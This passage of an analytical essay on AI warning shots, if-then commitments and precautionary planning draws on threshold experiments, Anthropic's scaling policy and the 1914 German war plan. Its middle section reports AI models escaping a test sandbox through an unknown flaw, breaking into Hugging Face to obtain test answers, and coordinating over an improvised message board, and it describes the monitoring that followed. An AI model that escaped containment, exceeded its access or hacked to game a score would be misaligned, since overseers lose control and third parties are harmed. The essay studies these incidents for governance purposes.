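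Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would recognize when general AI was near. He wrote that Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before Fermi oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky expected that many AI researchers would believe general AI was near only when a machine impressed them in conversation or their own work stopped feeling difficult. Machines have since become very impressive in conversation, and people still disagree about what that means, much as he expected.

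Katja Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that even fires don't have alarms of this kind. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a real alarm. In another film, people who heard an alarm mostly waited until someone in a vest told them to go. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

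Grace thinks that fire alarms mainly alert people who are asleep or too far away to smell smoke. Otherwise, they work because someone has arranged in advance for people to respond to them. If a university requires students to leave when the alarm rings, a student can obey without looking frightened. Whoever wrote the rule could also do so without looking frightened, because there was no smoke at the time. Someone who says "I'm not worried, but I'll leave if the alarm rings" can likewise leave without seeming afraid. This is a good argument for if-then commitments, and for asking people who are far from the emergency to write them.

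Without an alarm, she says, people usually become concerned gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each person who takes the danger seriously makes it easier for the next to do so. Her examples include the campaign against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the biologists who called for caution over recombinant DNA (genes that scientists have cut and joined) despite opposition from colleagues. She also isn't sure that groups are wrong to be calmer than individuals, since the smoke was harmless and a person alone may sometimes overreact.

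Grace seems to be right about how people come to take a danger seriously. Worrying about AI is no longer very embarrassing now that the heads of OpenAI propose limits on it. But the process she describes is slow. Scientists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals damaging it, in 1987. That was fast enough for ozone, but within months, AI systems went from never beating AISI's hardest test network to beating it every time.

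Grace also notices that people who share a concern tend to form a side whose members support one another and look down on outsiders. This helps the concern spread at first but may later prevent agreement, as Yudkowsky and Soares think has happened with dangerous virus research.

### Games with a disaster threshold

Even when embarrassment doesn't stop people from acting, they still have to decide who will pay. Countries might all agree that a danger is real, but each hope that the others will deal with it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten.

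Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and put them into a common pool. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but the pledges were not binding.

In half the games, the students knew the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Groups avoided the disaster in 18 of these 20 games, and in each of the two failures a single member had given far less than expected. In the other half, the students knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Disaster was certain in 16 of these 20 games and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. Groups contributed just under 80 chips on average, compared with just over 150 when they knew the threshold.

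The difference comes from how much an extra chip is worth. When everyone knows the threshold and the others have contributed their share, a student who withholds five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The student who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the payment, so an expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.20. It returns €2 to the group, so all ten would be better off if everyone bought them, but no student gains by buying one alone.

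Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference. When the students knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. For AI, this suggests that governments could cooperate while disagreeing about exactly how bad a takeover would be, but that disagreement about where the danger begins would harm cooperation much more.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. If the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 price only if R is less than about 15.8. They compared five ranges, with ten groups each.

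| Threshold, in chips | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Decisive, if the others give their share | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that weren't certain to escape still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. When it was 140 to 160, every group failed. A warning that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a major scientific advance, but it would not have saved any group in this game.

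Warnings also tend to arrive partway through the response to a threat. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. After round five, they unexpectedly learned that the range was higher and narrower, either 135 to 165 or 145 to 155, depending on the group.

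Both warnings made people contribute more, but only 28 percent of groups with the vaguer warning and 36 percent with the more precise one reached 150 tokens. Groups that faced an uncertain high threshold from the start, with no warning, did about as well, at 28 percent. When players knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, 64 percent of groups succeeded.

Part of the reason is that the warning could come too late for a group to make itself fully safe. Five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had contributed 60 by the time of the warning, roughly what the theory predicts for players who cooperate, could therefore reach no more than 160, while the threshold might be as high as 165.

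The players in these games had small sums at stake and no governments, inspectors or courts. Some of the ways AI differs from the games make it harder to manage. In the games, one member's extra chips could make up for another's missing ones, but a company that stops training can't make up for one that continues. Opinions about where AI becomes dangerous also vary far more than the games' range of 20 chips in 150. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs much smaller than GPT-4's, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability alone makes a model dangerous.

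Fear won't make countries obey a treaty's exact limit if nobody knows where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend changing what countries gain by cheating. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so once enough countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. An AI agreement could restrict trade in advanced chips in the same way. Governments would have to negotiate the penalties in advance, but the penalties would work without a precise warning.

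### When warnings have worked

The cases and experiments suggest six conditions for a warning to be useful. AI takeover meets some of them much better than others.

| Condition | Evidence | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| People can measure the danger itself | Held for asteroids; failed in the nuclear false alarms | Partly: tests measure abilities better than intentions |
| The warning leaves enough time for the response | Held for 2024 YR4; failed in the token game | Met for safeguards that developers already know how to build, but probably not for a new treaty |
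| Someone can check a doubtful warning before taking a step that nobody can undo | Held in 1979 and, through Petrov's judgement, in 1983 | Met for pausing a model, if people still control it; not for military strikes |
| People have chosen the response and given someone authority to order it | Held at Pinatubo; failed at Armero | Partly within some companies; hardly at all between countries |
| Acting on a false alarm costs the decision-maker little | Held for 2024 YR4; failed at Armero | Mostly unmet, because a pause may hand the lead to a rival |
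| Each party gains by acting if the others do | Held in games with a known threshold; failed with a wide range | Unmet without penalties for those who carry on |

An AI developer can usually investigate a warning for a few days before deciding what to do, whereas Petrov had minutes to judge a nuclear one. A mistaken pause also does no permanent harm, unlike a mistaken nuclear launch. These advantages last only while the developer can still stop the model, and they help little if competition makes a few days seem too long to wait.

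The last three conditions in the table depend on laws, agreements and penalties, which people can prepare before any sign appears. Colombia could have decided in October 1985 who would order people out of Armero and on what evidence, even without better warning signs from the volcano.

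## What AI warnings and thresholds have led to so far

In 2026, people began to learn how companies and governments respond to warnings about AI itself. AI models broke into other organisations' computers, a leading developer told investors that it had reached one of its own thresholds, and politicians drafted rules. Few of these warnings went unanswered, but the company concerned could choose, shorten or end almost every response so far by itself.

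### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

Supporters of MIRI's proposed halt have tried to work out beforehand which warning shots would lead to effective action against superintelligence. They list eight conditions:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- **Timely:** it happens while people can still prevent the catastrophe.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
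- **Sudden:** the harm comes quickly enough for society to experience it as a single moment.
- **Unexpected:** it surprises the people whose minds have to change.
- **Attribution:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not AI did.
- **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- **Response:** somebody has already prepared a legitimate policy, and well-placed people are arguing for it.

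Some of these conditions conflict. An event can be both likely and unexpected only if the people who expect it are not the people who need to be persuaded. More harmful events are also likely to come later, when there is less time to act.

A pandemic created with AI's help would be visceral and sudden, but people might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still don't know where Covid-19 or the 1918 flu began. Even if they traced a new virus to its maker, they would still have to show that an AI had helped. The AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer to conceal them, and a careful attacker would divide the work among several accounts and models. There might also be little backlash against AI, because doctors would be using it to fight the disease. Governments could be too busy with the pandemic for AI policy, while the AI companies carried on much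 as before.

Military uses of AI mostly fail as warnings because they arrive gradually and armies find them useful. In 2017 the United States began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse data from many sensors, and about 80,000 US military personnel now use it. Image recognition sped up targeting tenfold, and language models have since sped it up another fivefold, but no single moment shocked the public. Armed robots facing a crowd would be more shocking, but people might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30 percent, which is more likely to increase other armies' demand for them than support for a ban.

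Cyberattacks on power, water or fuel supplies are more likely and easier to attribute. In 2021, hackers without today's AI attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, and the company's shutdown caused fuel shortages and panic buying across the southeastern United States. But people have heard warnings about such attacks for years, so a somewhat larger one might surprise few people. Companies could also argue that the best defence against AI hackers is more AI.

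The supporters conclude that quite possibly no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. Their list of eight conditions helps identify where a warning might fail, but requiring all eight is too strict. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 17 percent of the time. Yet governments signed the Montreal Protocol in response to ozone damage that built up slowly and that nobody could see. The supporters allow that several smaller warnings and imperfect policies might lead to effective governance, though they doubt there is time.

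### The Hugging Face break-in

Their verdicts don't cover an AI that escapes from its own developer's test, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 21 that it had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such tasks. The models had no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

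OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team separately detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own computers. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. OpenAI later deactivated it.

| Condition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Likely | Met, since it happened |
| Timely | Met: people stopped the models and could still change how they trained and tested the next ones |
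| Visceral | Mostly unmet: the models took code and credentials, but cut off no essential service |
| Sudden | Met for the public, though signs had been building up inside OpenAI for weeks |
| Unexpected | Partly met: OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but expects more like it |
| Attribution | Met: the developer itself said that its models were responsible |
| Backlash | Partly met: some people wanted slower development, others wanted more AI for defence |
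| Response | Partly met: companies could pause their own work, but had no agreed way to slow down together |

The clear attribution is valuable because it prevented the kind of dispute over origins that followed Covid-19. However, the incident provides only limited evidence about takeover. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, described the models as trying to get a high score, with no longer-term scheme. The incident was therefore a strong warning about abilities and weak containment, but a weaker one about AI systems that hide their goals.

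The backlash came partly from inside the industry. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. At the same time, OpenAI argued that defenders need highly capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and Hugging Face's chief executive called for every defender to have broad access to AI. These arguments are the redirected backlash that MIRI's supporters predict for cyberattacks.

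### The alerts before the break-in

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's later technical report on the incident. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call let the test continue. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

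As at Armero, detection worked but the response failed. Responding would have been much less disruptive here, since nobody had to evacuate a town and the staff could have stopped the test and restarted it later.

OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes. If they can't resolve an alert in that time, the activity pauses automatically. This small if-then commitment should help when an alert arrives at night or nobody is sure what to do. It might not have helped on June 27, when people looked at the alert and made the wrong decision. A rule that required a pause until a second team agreed to continue would also guard against such mistakes, but would cause more interruptions.

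OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search in which Anthropic found break-ins by its own models, and Meta reported break-ins by its models too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

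Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company then paused some testing and training, though some reports gave the impression that it had stopped training its unreleased models altogether. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks while it built a tool to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk exercises were still waiting for a manual review.

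Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. His objection is fair, because each company chose what to pause and when it had done enough, and outsiders had no standard for judging whether it had restarted too soon.

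Outside checks can also weaken after a warning. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the first time AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release. This was in September, a month after AISI had reported the actions of Mythos 5. The timing doesn't show that AISI's report led to the loss of access, but the case does show that a developer can decide whether a particular tester gets to look for the next warning.

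### Signs that people might once have promised to act on

Another argument that people ignore warnings is based on what an if-then commitment for AI might have said in 2020. It might well have required a pause if an AI behaved deceptively, seemed misaligned, or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done these things or come close. Some people who want a pause therefore argue for "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which companies would now do what they would have promised in 2020. Since nobody knows which protections are appropriate, companies would have to pause at least until safety researchers agreed on some and the companies put them in place.

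On this view, people should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous, even if they aren't sure it has crossed the imagined threshold.

The argument is a useful check on people's tendency to get used to things. Someone choosing a threshold in 2020 had no product launch to protect and hadn't yet seen several harmless examples of AI deception, so their judgement might be better than that of a company that has to stop work next week.

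But it is easy to choose a threshold after seeing the result. Suppose people in 2020 could have named 20 alarming signs, each with an independent 10 percent chance of appearing by now even if AI was safe. There would be an 88 percent chance that at least one had appeared, and anyone who wanted a pause could say it was the one that mattered. A fairer test would use only thresholds published beforehand, including those that AI has not reached.

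### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It pledged to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect people from them. The policy divided the protections into levels, and levels 2 and 3 were fairly detailed. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what such capable models would require. It suspected that the most demanding protections would be beyond any single company, and hoped governments would have recognised the danger by then and would help.

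The promise had some effect. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed better tools for blocking requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and it applied that level to the relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy.

In February 2026, however, version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) explains that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong case that their risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Such studies are also slow, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

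Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about AI safety. Some of the protections it had in mind looked impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable hacking organisations "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

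The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some cases.

This is better than keeping a promise on paper and quietly redefining it. But the promise to pause was meant for the situation Anthropic describes, in which the protections aren't ready and nobody else is stopping. Sceptics have little reason to agree to a commitment that lapses when it becomes hard to keep, because they can't expect the other side to keep its part. Ambiguous test results are also a reason to act earlier. Anthropic acted early when the protections were manageable, but uncertainty made it harder to persuade anyone else to do the same.

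Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that by racing to set an example, the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. After Anthropic filed its plans to sell shares in October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would let independent evaluators in but would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

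Mowshowitz also took from the filing that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Using AI to build better AI is therefore both a danger sign and a commercial goal for Anthropic, whereas people who watch for asteroids have no reason to want an impact.

### A threshold met by forecast

The revised policy still included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year. Because extra staff or computing power could also speed up progress, the second applies only if AI plausibly accounts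 for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic, METR and outside commentators disagreed for much of the autumn about whether this had happened. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, joined the debate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
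| August | Anthropic | Progress has accelerated, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Anthropic | This has already happened in the past, and it may be about to reach the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | Its models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15 |
| November 6 | Cotra | The threshold seems to have been crossed already |
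| November 9 | Anthropic | Its newest model, Mythos 5.2, has probably not reached the threshold by itself |
| November 10 | Anthropic | It has met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expects to build |

The positions of November 9 and 10 are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The earlier disagreement was over a very small difference. METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's private risk report implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Over a year, that differs from a factor of 2 by about 11 days of ordinary progress, surely less than anyone can measure reliably. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

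If it had, Anthropic's decision on November 10 came 118 days late. At twice the usual pace, almost eight months of ordinary progress would happen in that time. The company was right to allow itself to use forecasts, since benchmark results appear only after the research that produced them. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment, and its filing doesn't identify the models the company has in mind or give their expected dates.

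Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website. The company disclosed it in an amendment to the document it had to give people before selling them shares. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so securities law may have done as much as the safety policy to make this warning public.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all of its critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by both staff and AI systems. It also plans more security research, more thorough checks of its models' alignment, and further risk reports. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The threshold therefore mainly triggers more monitoring and disclosure, which is useful only if somebody can still act on the findings.

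### The six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced a delay, which news reports described differently. Lotz (2026) called it a training delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nolan (2026) referred to the model's release in the headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but explained in the article that the company had pushed back training.

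*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, in which he writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining will now begin in January instead of November. The model's release may be later as a result, but Anthropic did not decide to delay it.

There is no good evidence that the threshold caused the delay. Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and especially more time to protect the model's weights. He says no incident, or credible worry about one, prompted the decision. He doesn't mention the threshold, and the policy didn't require a delay. Only 20 days earlier, the company had announced that it met the threshold, so the same evidence may have influenced both decisions, but this is a guess.

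Anthropic's delay in training its latest AI model is in some ways closer to a fixed plan than to an if-then commitment, because the company acted without waiting for a new sign of danger. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei has not published a test that outsiders could use to judge whether the company should be satisfied.

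Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay in training very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and the company can use better methods when training begins. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even a week would be short compared with the six-week wait. By the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new AI model for research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept to the rule throughout the period of fastest progress.

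These estimates depend on an uncertain forecast of how AI improves itself, and they measure only how much later the danger arrives. Better security could be worth having even if it didn't delay the danger. Amodei also said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. Those transfers may matter more than when one training run begins.

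Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. This is some evidence that a short delay need not frighten investors, although a one-day rise can have many causes. Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend, unconfirmed by Anthropic, of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may also have welcomed the delay because they expected it to make little difference.

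### What governments have done

The US government's main response has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29 and can leave. Amodei notes that the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he welcomes American moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The accord now has some deadlines. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

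Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set tests for frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
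| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside companies, and allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

None of these is law. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028. By comparison, AI models went from first beating AISI's small, weakly defended test network to beating its hardest one in only about eight months.

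On November 30, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He intends to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact is still a proposal, and countries have yet to decide what would happen to a company or government that broke it.

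### Whether the warnings went unheeded

AI warnings led to some action in 2026. Two of the leading companies interrupted valuable work, their employees asked for outside control, and legislators wrote bills that would provide it. No new law had passed by early December, but less than five months had gone by since OpenAI's disclosure, so this is weak evidence that governments will do nothing. The World Health Organization's members took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement after it declared Covid-19 an emergency.

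The warnings so far have also made people more likely to use the next one well. MIRI's supporters want a policy to be ready before a shock, and there are now several drafts that a frightened legislature could pass quickly. These drafts would help even if none becomes law before then. But waiting for a shock means relying on another warning, which might come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

The company pauses, such as Astra's delay, don't show whether a developer would stop for years. They were short, the companies expected to solve the immediate problem, and no rival overtook them as a result. Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative. If it finds its protections inadequate and extends the delay while a competitor moves ahead, that will be much better evidence that a company can keep to a precaution that puts it at a disadvantage. If it resumes on time, outsiders will need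 to see its evidence to know whether it met a higher standard or became impatient.

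## What a fixed plan costs if it is wrong, rigid or evaded

A company can justify delaying one training run for six weeks without being sure that the danger is real, because it loses fairly little. A decades-long worldwide ban on frontier development would need much better reasons. If the danger was never real, people would have given up whatever medicines, wealth and knowledge AI could have brought them, and they might never find out that the ban was unnecessary. Waiting for a warning before imposing a ban avoids most of that loss but risks the catastrophe.

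### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a danger will cause a catastrophe with probability p if nobody acts, and the loss would be L. A prevention plan costs C if people begin it now and K if they begin the same plan after a warning. Either way, it fails with probability q. If the danger is real, d is the probability that a warning comes and people act on it in time. If it isn't, f is the probability that a false alarm leads them to carry out the plan anyway. The expected costs are then:

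- acting now: C + pqL
- waiting: pd(K + qL) + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fK

Acting now is therefore better when

C < p(1 − d)(1 − q)L + [pd + (1 − p)f]K

The first term on the right is the loss the plan would have prevented in cases where no warning works. The second is what people who wait should expect to spend on the plan anyway.

Nobody knows the real values for AI, so these numbers are only illustrative. Let p be 0.1, q be 0.3, f be 0.2 and L be 1,000 units, with a plan that costs 20 units whenever it starts. If d is 0.6, the right side is 32.8, which is more than 20, so people should act now. If d is 0.9, the right side is 12.4, so they should wait. The two sides are equal when d is about 0.79.

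That is a demanding standard for a warning system. d is the probability that the first three of a warning's four links all succeed (a sign appears, somebody detects it, and those in power believe it and act). If each has a 90 percent chance of success, d is only 0.73, and acting now is still slightly better.

Other assumptions move the turning point a long way.

| Change to the example | Act now if d is below |
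|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| The danger has a 50% chance of being real | 0.98 |
| The danger has a 2% chance of being real | Never: wait, however poor the warnings |
| The plan fails 80% of the time | 0.20 |
| The plan costs 60 whenever it starts | 0.33 |
| The plan costs 20 now but 60 after a warning | 0.95 |
| False alarms are 50% likely | 0.87 |

Two people who agree completely about warnings will probably still disagree about a fixed plan if one puts the danger at 2 percent and the other at 50 percent. More false alarms make acting now look better, because people who would end up carrying out the plan anyway save little by waiting. In practice, people might instead stop believing the alarms, which would lower d and also favour acting now.

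The formula also assumes that the plan works equally well whenever it starts, but a rushed plan might be worse. If a plan begun after a warning failed half the time, waiting would cost 60.4 units even with d at 0.9, compared with 50 for acting now. People may also learn something while they wait. If that reduced the later plan's failure rate to 10 percent, waiting with d at 0.6 would cost 50.8, almost the same as acting now. Governments that had planned around Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers, which had nanotechnology at the top, would have gained a lot from a better-informed plan. It is hard to say which effect is larger for AI.

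### Plans that could cause a catastrophe

If L is infinite, as Taleb and colleagues hold for extinction, the first term on the right is infinite too. Any finite sacrifice is then worth making to avert this danger or any other imaginable one.

The same reasoning leads to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe a stranger who claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a large enough promise can make up for any chance of lying short of certainty. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a danger should meet a minimum standard of plausibility before it gets much attention. Many people think AI takeover would meet that standard, so it mainly helps with more fanciful dangers.

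Infinite losses cause a different problem if the plan could itself cause a disaster. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to offset global warming. If a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming the particles had masked would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster.

Suppose a plan has a probability h of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Acting now always carries that risk, while waiting carries it only if a warning, true or false, leads people to carry out the plan. In the example with d at 0.6, acting now is better only if h is below about 1.7 percent.

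If L is infinite, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so the plan gains no automatic advantage. If people compare only the chances of catastrophe, the plan is worth starting now if h is below about 3.7 percent. This limit is looser because it ignores the plan's ordinary costs, so treating extinction as infinitely bad can lead people to accept a more dangerous plan.

Cremer and Kemp call the danger created by reacting to a risk "response risk". The worst response risks of a plan to prevent AI takeover are probably a war over enforcement and a permanent tyranny. The tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Nobody can calculate the chance of either, but past plans give some idea of how a plan can go wrong.

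### The German war plan of 1914

Before the First World War, German generals expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. They planned to march through Belgium, defeat France in about forty days, and then turn east. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) explains that the generals set a destination for every day of the advance. In 1913 the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, cancelled the alternative plan for a large deployment in the east. From then on, Germany could not fight Russia without first attacking France.

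On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II thought Britain had offered to keep France neutral if Germany didn't attack it, so he told Moltke to send the whole army east. By Moltke's own account, retold in The Spectator's *General von Moltke's Memoirs* (1923), he replied that a million men could not suddenly change direction and that the Kaiser would get "a mere mass of armed men", without organisation or supplies. Late that evening they learned that Britain had made no such offer, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked. The German army invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed, and Britain entered the war.

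Moltke may have been wrong about the trains. According to an article on HistoryNet, Hermann von Staab, who ran the army's railway department, learned of the conversation only after the war. In 1925 he published a book arguing that he could have moved a million troops east in ten days. Both men were defending their reputations. But if Staab was right, Germany had more freedom than its top general believed, and Moltke could have learned this by asking Staab.

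The plan also gave Germany's leaders reasons to act quickly. It required a surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège, which, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016), left no room for political solutions. It was also going out of date, since Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, had written it in 1905, when defeat and revolution had weakened Russia. By about 1910 the Russians could mobilise faster, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 Germany would have no prospect of winning. In December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". An AI plan that relies on one country's temporary lead could create a similar temptation to act before the lead disappears.

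Historians disagree about how much to blame the plan. Hamilton, in *War Planning*, argues that small groups of leaders in each country weighed the threats and chose war. He describes their planning as a continuous and often disorderly process, with last-minute changes, rather than a finished document that leaders simply obeyed. Stein adds that Germany's political leaders had explicitly approved the army's plan. These are good replies to the claim that timetables caused the war. But the plan still largely determined whom Germany would attack once its leaders had chosen to fight, and, as Hamilton himself notes, it had no second step in case the first one failed, which it did within six weeks, at the Marne.

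The case also counts against if-then commitments. Germany's plan was close to one, since war with Russia would automatically set the armies moving against France. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a modern version in which states program "red lines" into fleets of armed drones. One side crosses a line, the other side's drones respond too strongly, and that response crosses another line. Leaders who want to stop the escalation find it technically difficult and fear looking weak. Almost everyone dies in the war that follows. The story is fiction, but it shows how ruling out argument over a response can also prevent leaders from correcting a mistake.

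As with the nuclear false alarms, rigidity matters most when nobody can undo the response. Officials can lift a cap on training, but stopping AI services that hospitals rely on could do serious harm before the services are restored. Germany could also have avoided its 1913 mistake with modest effort, because the Kaiser would have had a second option if the staff had kept the eastern plan up to date.

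### The Soviet biological weapons programme

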